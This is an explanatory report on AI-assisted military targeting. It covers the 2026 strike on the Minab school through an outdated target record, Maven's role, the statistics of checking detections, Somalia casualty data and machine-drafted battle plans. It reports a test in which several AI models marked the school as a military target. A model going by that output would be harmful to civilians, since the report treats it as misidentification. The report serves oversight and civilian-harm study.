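On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, puts the death toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers. Human Rights Watch (2026) checked lists of names against the identifying details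 on body bags and caskets, and could immediately match some of them.

The building's history is well established, because several organisations examined satellite images and reached similar conclusions. It was once inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls followed. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, reports that the school had a website and was active on social media. An image from December 2025 showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the yard, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian retelling of CNN's reporting.

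The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. An unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation followed (Michigan Public, 2026).

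The Pentagon has not published the result. In October 2026 an official said the investigation was continuing, with no updates. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites sources who say senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections but had not made a final decision on timing. The latest published finding by an official body came in September, when the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not taken every practicable step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment.

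Almost everything known about the data behind the strike therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. They agree on the main point, that the records still listed the building as a military target.

### How an old label reached the strike list

The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) explains that each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. The agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or the intelligence staff of US Central Command, which ran the war. The record that reached Central Command coded the school building as a military target, and officers there used this outdated information to create the coordinates.

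In March, people familiar with the strike still disagreed about whether the building's location or its description was wrong. One told the Post that the building was on the list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and could not say whether the missile had hit the wrong building or the intelligence was wrong. Later accounts mostly support the second explanation, that the missiles hit the intended building but the record misdescribed it.

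In 2019 an analyst recorded modifications to the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. A supervisor who looked only at the main record would not have seen the note, and would have had to know the other system existed to ask about it.

The accounts are less consistent about the age of the information. CNN's sources said the intelligence on many of the targets, including the Guard facility beside the school, was more than ten years old. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* mentions a New York Times finding that officials had relied on imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. Imagery that old would date from about 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. The military's image may have been older than reported, or it may have shown these features and nobody recognised them. A record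 and the image attached to it may also have different dates.

CNN reported in July that the targeting system carried warnings that some records were out of date and needed review, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Adding a flagged record to the strike list required a senior officer's approval. CNN's sources said that commanders gave that approval for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

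*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts first updated the records of mobile targets and those that posed the greatest threat, which left many fixed sites unverified. That order is understandable, since a missile launcher's old position is nearly useless and the launcher might fire on US forces. But the harm from a wrong entry does not depend on how much of a threat the target poses. Staff could have ranked the fixed sites by the chance that civilians were now inside and checked those most likely to hold civilians before the strikes.

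Central Command's civilian-harm team works on such questions, mapping the civilian surroundings of a target and assessing who may be present. But cuts had reduced the team from ten people to one, and it did not review the school site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. Bloomberg's account does not establish whether one would have caught the error.

### Whether a human verified the target

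In a letter to the Pentagon dated 12 March, Representatives Jacobs, Ansari and Crow asked whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target and, if so, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" More than 120 House Democrats supported the letter. The investigation should be able to establish this, but its findings are not public.

People did check the target in one sense, because US practice requires humans to vet targets and sign off on them. In a letter, the Office of Senator Kaine complains that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after the analyst raised concerns in 2019. The Senator does not describe what each revalidation involved. Officers may have obtained a new image and made a separate mistake each time, or they may have reread the old entry and renewed it, in which case five revalidations would be no better evidence than one. The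 second case would be the duplicated-source problem spread over several years, and a list of recent review dates could have made the record look well supported.

It seems that either no one checked the data against independent evidence or the check failed. According to the New York Times, intelligence officers are expected to check old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and examines satellite pictures. Reporters have not established whether anyone requested a recent image of the school, who saw it if so, or who gave the final approval.

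CNN and Bloomberg also describe somewhat different failures. CNN reports that commanders had a warning and set it aside. Bloomberg reports that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, which suggests that they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Both accounts may be true, because different people handle a target at different stages and a warning in one system may not transfer with the record to another. Displaying the warning might have been enough if it never reached officers, but making it more visible would have done little if they already had it.

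Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The record of the school would support that worry even if no AI had been involved, because people can approve an old entry just as easily on paper.

The staff may also have had little opportunity to learn from the mistake. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of its usual assessment, in which analysts review all the imagery and intelligence about a strike. According to his sources, Central Command restricted the interview findings to a handful of officers while commanders were still planning strikes. A US official replied that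 the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage of the assessment.

### Maven's part in the strike

According to Bloomberg's sources, the school site was entered into Maven along with other potential targets, with its military classification uncorrected, and Maven's output included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The Washington Post had already reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. A former senior defence official cautioned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was behind the school strike, because the United States had been preparing target lists for Iran for decades and he would have been surprised if the site wasn't already on one.

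None of the reports claims that an image classifier misidentified the school as a base. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human failing in wartime. This is compatible with the later finding that staff relied too heavily on Maven. People had labeled the site years earlier, the software kept the label and ranked the site, and some of those who might have questioned the label thought the software was checking it. It is still unknown how Maven ranked this site, or whether the language model Claude had anything to do with the record.

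Palantir says that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users of such tools often form their own ideas of what the tools do. If Maven had no function for finding stale data, users checking whether an output was plausible could not treat the absence of a flag as evidence that the record was current.

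Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter, who said it had already found some anomalies. This may well help, but how much depends on which data the function can reach, because software that rechecks the main database will not find a note in a separate system. Staff who know about the function will also have more reason to hold the expectation that misled some of them before, and may look less carefully themselves.

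### Who can check the assumptions built into a tool

The error at Minab was in a single record, and someone with a recent photograph could have found it. Assumptions inside a model are harder to find. In older rule-based software, a programmer specifies which features make an object count as a missile. A machine-learning model forms its own rule from its training examples, and the rule may depend on something irrelevant, like the snow behind the huskies. The ICRC comments point out that the more complex the task, the more assumptions the tool contains, and the harder they are to show to users or test. Even a user who is willing to assess an output may therefore be unable to.

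A supervisor with a few minutes per nomination can't audit training data. The developers can, and so can the military's testers if the contract gives them access. They can ask where the examples came from, who labelled them, and which landscapes, seasons and kinds of people are missing. Even they can't fill every gap, because data about combat are scarce. For some questions, CSET thinks traditional intelligence methods may be more valuable, since analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the context.

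Testers cannot know where a unit will use the tool, so somebody has to check again where it is used. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a tool may be used, and that units go through regular certification and share performance figures with data scientists. It also suggests that each unit have a Responsible AI Officer, who would record flaws in the tools and users' mistakes, much as safety officers record accidents. The officer could tell a supervisor, for instance, that a model does badly in snow or that a data feed has been down since Tuesday.

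These arrangements apply to the tool, so a unit could certify its software, train its operators and record every incident, and still receive a ten-year-old entry from another agency's database. Whoever maintains that entry is responsible for it, but the volume of records can overwhelm them, as a person familiar with the process told the Washington Post about the analysts at Central Command. The supervisor is then the last person who can ask for a newer picture.

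The ICRC wants designers to let users cross-check an output against another source. A system could do this by showing the date of the underlying observation, the original source of each report and any notes held elsewhere about the site. It could also block a record with an unresolved age warning until someone attached newer evidence. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, a senior officer's approval was enough to pass on such a record.

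## Checking detections and target nominations

When an output is a new detection rather than an old database entry, the supervisor can usually open the image it came from. For the launcher at the edge of the wood, this is a few seconds of drone video with a yellow box drawn on it. How much the supervisor can learn from the video depends partly on how the box was produced.

### From an image to a label and a score

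A detection tool learns from labelled images. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, compares this to a child who calls every truck a car at age one but may recognise brands and models by three. More examples help an algorithm too, though not indefinitely. Algorithms can process more imagery than people can, but they are not necessarily more accurate.

A trained tool converts a patch of the image into numbers that describe its edges, shapes and textures, and combines these into a raw value, z, for each label it has learned. A common formula called softmax turns the raw values into scores that add up to 1:

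score of a label = e^z for that label / sum of e^z for all labels

Suppose the raw values are 2.0 for a launcher, 1.2 for a crane truck and 0.1 for a bus. The scores are then 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09. If the vehicle is a drilling rig and the training images contained none, the three scores still add up to 1, and "launcher" may still score highest. Some tools have a "none of these" label or score each label separately, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

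The threshold then determines what appears on the screen. At a threshold of 0.6, the supervisor sees a box marked "launcher", but raising the threshold to 0.7 removes it. The supervisor may never learn that "crane truck" came second with 0.28. That second label would be worth displaying because it suggests what to look for.

### Checking one detection

In the shortest check, a person answers yes or no. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps studied satellite pictures that a program had just scanned for targets. The program had selected a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. After they decided the selection was right, the system sent a message to a mobile rocket launcher.

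A fuller check of the launcher at the wood would begin with the original image, with the box and label hidden if the interface allows it. The supervisor should look at the whole frame and decide whether it has enough detail to support any label. A 12-metre launcher is 24 pixels long if each pixel covers half a metre, but only 4 pixels long if each covers three metres, and at that size a supervisor's agreement adds very little to the software's guess.

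The next step is to compare the image with one from another sensor or an earlier date. If the same object stood in the same place six months ago and grass has since grown around it, it is more likely to be a wreck or a decoy than a working launcher. A thermal image may show whether the engine is warm. In the corps's first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm identified an inflatable tank in the open, according to C4ISRNET, and the system passed the data to a Marine missile system. Finding the inflatable was the right result because it stood in for a real tank, but in a war the same detection would mean that an enemy decoy had worked.

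The supervisor must also check that both sensors recorded the same object. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a study by the research organisation CNA, describes a pilot who wrongly linked information about a threat to the location of civilians and friendly forces, and attacked the wrong place, an error CNA calls a misassociation. A radar return from a real launcher could similarly seem to confirm that a crane truck two kilometres away is a launcher.

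The supervisor then considers civilian explanations, because someone who asks only whether the object could be a launcher will usually find that it could. It helps to name each explanation, since each gives the supervisor different evidence to look for. A crane truck should be near building work, a drilling rig should be near a well or a new hole, and a lorry carrying pipes should soon drive on. The supervisor also considers how common these vehicles are in the area.

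Finally, the supervisor accepts the detection, rejects it or requests more collection, such as another drone pass. More collection makes sense if it could change the decision and the object will still be there when the results arrive. The interface should record "this is not a launcher" separately from "I can't tell". If it records both as rejections, the staff will later count unclear images as software errors.

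Whether the check has any effect depends on what happens to the detection afterwards. A rejected launcher detection may remain on the shared map, or the tool may flag the same truck again on the drone's next pass and send it to another supervisor who doesn't know about the rejection.

### Base rates and the threshold

The earlier example had 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles. Suppose there are now 200, and the tool still flags 90 percent of them and 5 percent of the other 9,800 vehicles. It produces 180 true alerts and 490 false ones, so the share that is right is

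180 / (180 + 490) = 180/670 ≈ 27%

With 100 launchers in the area, 15 percent of the software's alerts were right. If ordinary vehicles replaced 90 of those launchers, only about 2 percent would be right, but the software would still produce about 509 alerts. If ordinary vehicles replaced all 100, it would produce 500. A large number of alerts is therefore weak evidence that enemy launchers are present.

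The staff can change the mix by moving the threshold. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical. The last row assumes each alert takes two minutes to check.

| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 190 | 180 | 120 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 1,470 | 490 | 49 |
| Total alerts | 1,660 | 670 | 169 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 11% | 27% | 71% |
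| Launchers missed | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Hours of checking | 55 | 22 | 6 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 501 alerts and 60 launchers, so the supervisor does about 17 minutes of extra checking per additional launcher. Moving from the middle to the low threshold adds 990 alerts but only 10 launchers, which takes more than three hours of checking per launcher. Whether the extra checking is worthwhile depends on what one missed launcher could do and what else the supervisor could do with the time. The choice of threshold is a commander's decision, though in practice the threshold may be a default setting that nobody at the headquarters chose.

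At the middle threshold, the sharper of the two imaginary supervisors described earlier, who finds only 10 percent of wrong outputs sensible, would accept 171 launchers and 49 other vehicles. Suppose the staff also required confirmation by the radar described earlier, which confirms 80 percent of true detections and 5 percent of false ones. If the radar's errors were unrelated to the supervisor's, about 137 launchers and two or three other vehicles would remain. The requirement would also set aside 34 real launchers, which are good candidates for more intelligence collection rather than rejection.

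### Finding what the system did not flag

At the middle threshold, 20 launchers are among the 9,330 vehicles without a box, so even the most careful check of the 670 alerts will not reveal them.

*How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) quotes Lt. Gen. John Shanahan, who in 2017 described Maven's goal as finding "the juicy parts where there's activity" in video. Three-person teams of analysts were doing that job at the time. With software making the first pass, analysts would in theory spend more time confirming what it highlighted and less time discovering things themselves. That could leave them less time to notice what the software missed.

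To find misses, somebody has to search data that the tool did not flag. A random sample is the fairest way to do this, but it has to be large. An analyst would need about 17 hours to examine 500 of the 9,330 unflagged vehicles at two minutes each. That sample would contain one launcher on average and would have roughly a one in three chance of containing none. Even after finding none, the analyst could not rule out about 50 missed launchers among all the unflagged vehicles.

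Staff can find more missed launchers in the same time by searching where misses are likely, such as along forest tracks or among vehicles that scored just below the threshold, than by searching at random. But a targeted search won't give a fair estimate of how many launchers remain, and it is unlikely to find a well-camouflaged one that scored near zero.

A second source can help estimate the total number of launchers. Suppose radar, working separately, locates 50 launchers, and the detection tool had flagged 45 of them, which suggests that the tool finds about 90 percent. If it has correctly flagged 180, there are probably about 200 in all. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if some launchers are hard for both sensors to detect, such as those parked in tunnels. Staff can also test the tool by placing their own vehicles in the area, or review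 old video after a launcher has fired to see whether the tool ever flagged it.

Software can find things that people miss, too. A Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* describes an early US raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This is a good reason to have people and software search separately. The low end of the range Coffman gave in 2019 for people behind a gunsight was 80 percent. If soldiers find that share of the launchers and the tool finds 90 percent, together they will miss only 2 percent, or 4 of the 200, provided their misses are unrelated. If the soldiers only review the tool's alerts, together they will miss at least 20.

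### A correct detection of the wrong target

Manson has compared early object recognition to a James Bond chase through a marketplace, with labels such as "motorbike" and "basket" popping up on the screen. "It is simply just identifying what is in front of you," she said in an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment. Deciding that something may be attacked requires knowing what it is being used for, who is in it and who is nearby, and vehicle detectors usually aren't trained to determine any of these.

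The 2019 US raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound in the Syrian village of Barisha shows the difference. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports that most American surveillance was directed at the compound. About 300 metres away, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that they had been driving him home after a day's work at an olive press.

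The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

The detection itself was correct, and it was the kind of success Maven's developers wanted. If Barakat's account is accurate, the mistake was about who was in the vehicle. Shabibi's account goes straight from the detection to the commander's order, so we can't tell whether anyone tried to find out who was inside. There may have been little evidence to check the detection against. A tool that detects what people miss is most useful where few people are looking, which is also where the supervisor will have the least other evidence.

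People make the same mistake about vehicles they have found without much help. After a strike near El Buur in Somalia on 1 April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had destroyed one vehicle and killed five "terrorists", and that it assessed that no civilians had died. The Intercept (2019) reported that the command admitted a year later that a woman and a child were among the dead, so recognising the vehicle correctly had not prevented the mistake.

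Newer software does not yet look able to make this judgement itself. In 2026 Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, asked general-purpose models to identify military targets in satellite images of the school in Minab. The images were from 2024 and 2025, long after the school was separated from the neighbouring base. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the researchers counted an error if a model drew a box covering the school or placed a point inside the building's outline. Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, marking the school in 69 percent of trials.

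That was 22 of 32 trials, according to *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*, a Romanian report from Știrile ProTV. With so few trials, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 50 and 80 percent. OpenAI's models never marked the school with the ordinary satellite prompts, but did so in 28 to 41 percent of trials when the researchers presented the task as a game.

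Some of the test's prompts asked for up to three targets, which may encourage a model to name one even when its confidence is low, and the models had no other intelligence to work from. Anthropic told reporters that the test measured image recognition rather than competence in any real military operation, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. The test suggests that a supervisor should not treat a general-purpose model's agreement as independent confirmation that a building is military, though it does not show that any of these models contributed to the real strike.

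### What the accuracy figures measure

Published figures for Maven's accuracy vary widely. A week after its first combat trials began, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In 2019 the head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command said he still did not trust Maven, and its former director admitted that early versions had been right a little more than half the time, Breaking Defense reported. According to Lawfare's review of Manson's book, however, early detections were wrong more than half the time.

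The lowest reported accuracy figures are for unfamiliar conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises Shabibi's investigation, cites Manson as reporting that the first generation of models was less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as known difficulties, and reports that accuracy can fall below 30 percent when weather abruptly changes a desert landscape.

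These figures may not contradict one another, because "accuracy" can mean several things. At the middle threshold, the imaginary launcher tool finds 90 percent of launchers, 27 percent of its alerts are right, and it classifies 95 percent of all vehicles correctly. Its makers could truthfully advertise any of the three as its accuracy. A tool that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate by the last measure, because 9,800 of the 10,000 vehicles are not launchers.

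Coffman's figure of 80 to 85 percent for soldiers is the share of targets they found, while the software's "right a little more than half the time" seems to be the share of its alerts that were correct. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show whether people or software did better. A fair comparison would test both on the same images and count misses and false alarms separately.

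The early numbers are also too old to describe the models in use in 2026, which have had years of further training. More recent claims from the XVIII Airborne Corps and its partners mostly concern speed. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* credits the corps's new tools, including a Maven tool for surveying broad areas, with cutting the work on a target from days to minutes. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said a 20-person team at Fort Bragg had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither claim includes a rate of false alerts or missed targets, so neither helps a supervisor decide how sceptically to treat a detection.

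### Somalia before and after Maven

Another way to assess detection software is to look at civilian casualties after its introduction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that some advocates hope AI will reduce them. Shabibi looked for evidence of this in Somalia. According to Manson, US forces introduced Maven's software there in December 2017. Developers had initially trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Bot Mutiny gives the resulting figures, which come from Airwars' records of alleged US strikes.

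| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike for the other 19. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could also be due to chance. With so few strikes in the first period, a difference of that size would appear roughly a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

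Other things changed around the time Maven arrived. Shortly before, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used contractors more. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a separate investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, which also linked civilian harm to the rules for authorising strikes and found that night attacks caused the most casualties.

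Maven may still have caused some of the additional strikes, since its purpose includes finding more targets faster, so policy may not explain all of them. Shabibi concludes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (the Intercept version) that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That seems right, but the same data cannot show that Maven increased harm. Looser rules would probably have raised the death toll even without Maven, and could have hidden a modest benefit from better detection.

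The death counts are disputed. In early 2020, Africa Command still said that its attacks in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, the woman and child near El Buur. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that the command had tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019.

Airwars' own totals depend on which reports it includes. Its *US Forces in Somalia* lists at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 that US forces have confirmed or for which the reporting is fair. The November comparison lists 104 in just four years, so it probably includes weaker reports too.

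A Palantir spokesperson told the investigation that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but the reply, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, gave no figures for Somalia. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and may not always know. In February 2024 US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and US Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped identify targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally.

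When Airwars asked about the strike, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Without a record of which strikes began with a detection by software, nobody can compare them with the others. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products generated by AI. If that disclosure stayed with a detection through nomination and approval, investigators could at least tell which strikes to compare.

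## Checking machine-drafted plans

A supervisor can check many of the distances, weights, times and assumptions in a plan before anyone moves, but nobody can verify all of it in advance because it describes events that haven't happened. Military staffs already have a formal process for such checks, though they developed it for plans their own officers wrote.

### Where software enters the planning process

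The US Army's military decision-making process has seven steps. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action, wargames them against the enemy's likely reactions and compares the results. The commander then approves one, and the staff writes the order. Mission analysis means working out what the higher headquarters requires, which facts the staff can rely on, what it has to assume and what it still needs to learn.

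Software can now produce drafts at nearly every step of planning. Language models can summarise documents for mission analysis and write the text of the order. For the development step, Goecks and Waytowich built COA-GPT, which takes mission information as text or images and returns courses of action within seconds, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025). In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a programme to bring AI agents into planning and wargaming at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

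Errors can also carry from one of these steps to the next. If a summary leaves out a bridge's weight limit, every course of action may send tanks across the bridge, and the wargame may repeat the mistake.

### What a staff can calculate and what it has to judge

Before a staff compares courses of action, it checks that each one is suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete, and screens out any that fail. Marine Corps University's *COA War Game* lists these five criteria, and the Army uses the same ones.

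| Criterion | Question | What the staff can calculate | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Can the force do this with the time, space and resources it has? | Distances, fuel, loads, crossing times | Whether those rates will hold under fire or in mud |
| Acceptable | Is the gain worth the cost and risk? | Estimated losses, under stated assumptions | How much the objective is worth |
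| Suitable | Would it accomplish the mission as the commander intends? | Whether units arrive where and when the order requires | Whether their arrival would achieve the purpose |
| Distinguishable | Does it really differ from the other options? | Differences in routes, units and times | Whether the differences matter |
| Complete | Does it cover the whole operation? | Whether every listed task has a unit and a time | Whether the list leaves out a task |

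The criterion that options be distinguishable matters more when software drafts them quickly. A program can easily produce a hundred options that use the same road and differ only in their start times, which leaves the commander with effectively one option. Completeness is also harder to check than it looks, because software can confirm that every field in a template is filled but not that the template has all the fields this operation needs.

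The staff then scores the surviving options on criteria the commander chooses, such as speed or force protection. Suppose option A gets 5 points for speed and 2 for protection, while option B gets 2 and 4. A wins 7 to 6. If protection counts double, B wins 10 to 9. A supervisor who sees only the totals can't tell that the weights decided the result. People also make weighting errors without software. In 2016 the Army corrected errors in the instructions for weighting criteria in its staff manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014). The Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) replaced several chapters of that manual.

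### Moving a brigade across a river

Suppose a planning tool drafts the following for an armoured brigade. All the figures in this example are invented.

> The brigade's 900 vehicles will cross the highway bridge in darkness, starting at 22:00 and finishing before first light at 05:00. The 70,000 litres of fuel allotted for moving the tanks cover the 150-kilometre route. The enemy's reserve cannot reach the crossing before noon.

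An officer could read this twice and find nothing wrong. It is clear and specific, and its parts agree with one another.

The crossing time also seems right at first. If vehicles cross at 15 km/h, with 100 metres from the front of one to the front of the next, the bridge can take

15,000 metres per hour / 100 metres = 150 vehicles per hour

so 900 vehicles need six hours. The last one crosses at 04:00, with an hour of darkness to spare.

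But the bridge's weight limit is in an engineer report, and the draft doesn't mention it. The bridge can carry vehicles of up to 60 tonnes, and the brigade's 90 tanks weigh 67 tonnes each. (Engineers actually use a load class, which also accounts for how a vehicle spreads its weight.) The tanks will have to cross by raft. The brigade has two rafts, each of which carries two tanks and makes a round trip in 20 minutes, so together they move 12 tanks an hour:

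90 tanks / 12 per hour = 7.5 hours

If the rafts start at 22:00, the last tanks land at about 05:30, in daylight and in view of enemy drones. Starting the rafts at 21:00 would solve this, provided it is dark enough by then.

The fuel figure is correct for driving. At 5 litres per kilometre, 90 tanks need 67,500 litres to cover 150 kilometres. But a tank that waits with its engine running burns another 40 litres an hour, and the average wait in a queue that takes 7.5 hours to clear is 3.75 hours:

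90 × 3.75 × 40 = 13,500 litres

The total is now 81,000 litres, 11,000 more than the allotment. The crews could switch off their engines, but someone has to notice the problem and tell them to.

These checks need only a calculator and figures from the engineers and logisticians rather than from the draft. A tool that uses a calculator for its arithmetic would avoid the guessed march times that Pfaff warned about, but it would still get the crossing wrong if nobody gave it the weight limit.

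To check the claim about the enemy, the supervisor can first ask where "before noon" came from. Perhaps it rests on one report that the enemy's reserve might be refitting, which the draft presents as fact. The supervisor can then work out the earliest time the reserve could arrive. If it is 60 kilometres away, needs two hours to get ready and drives at 20 km/h, it could reach the river five hours after it notices the crossing. If it notices the first raft at 21:00, it could arrive at 02:00. By then, 60 tanks and 600 other vehicles would be across, with 30 tanks and 210 other vehicles still on the near bank.

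The supervisor can use arithmetic to show that the plan depends on the enemy reserve staying in place, but not to predict whether the enemy will notice or choose to move. That dependence is a good reason to keep a drone over the reserve and decide beforehand what to do if the reserve leaves its position.

The draft may also fail to serve the purpose of the operation. Suppose the commander wants the brigade to hold a road junction beyond the river by 06:00, before the enemy's reserve can use it. The draft puts the supply trucks first over the bridge because they are parked closest. The 810 vehicles that can use the bridge take about five and a half hours in any sequence, so the total crossing time looks fine. But the infantry who must hold the junction cross last. A supervisor would have to know why the commander wants the brigade across to see that the sequence is wrong.

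Finally, the supervisor has to think about options that aren't in the draft. Suppose the tool offered three nearly identical courses of action, all over the same bridge, with start times half an hour apart. None uses a stronger bridge 40 kilometres upstream. The tanks could cross there and return along the far bank, driving two hours each way. If they left at 21:00, they would all be opposite the original site by about 01:40, allowing for the length of the column. That is almost three hours earlier than by raft. The detour would take 36,000 litres more fuel for driving, and the tanks might meet the enemy on the way. The commander might reject it for either reason, but has to hear about it first. The staff might also consider sending only the infantry, or blocking the junction with artillery and not crossing at all.

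### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared machine-drafted options with human ones in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. It held three in Las Vegas in 2025. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first, in April, as a two-week event in which operators and software developers built prototypes together. The Air Force claimed that AI sped up the work sevenfold without adding mistakes.

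DASH 2, held in the summer, focused on choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), six company teams and one military team watched crews do this without software, then built tools to help them. The tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 per problem.

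The software's speed advantage depends on what is counted. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team behind the experiments, said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. By that measure, the software finished its set about 120 times as fast. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per option and got 400. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave a figure of 16 in remarks quoted by Collins (2026) in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*.

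DASH 3, in September, had harder problems and included operators from Canada and the United Kingdom. The tasks included planning long-range strikes, moving aircraft to other bases and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software produced courses of action in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

Officials described the quality of the options quite differently.

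| Speaker or source | Experiment | Statement about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Official release | DASH 2 | Accuracy was "on par with human performance"; one change to an algorithm would have raised validity from 70% to over 90% |
| Maj. Gen. Claude | DASH 2 | The options "weren't necessarily completely viable" |
| Official release | DASH 3 | 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the human ones |
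| Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant | DASH 3 | Some outputs were "about 80% solutions" |
| Col. Ohlund, in a later interview | DASH 3 | None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use |

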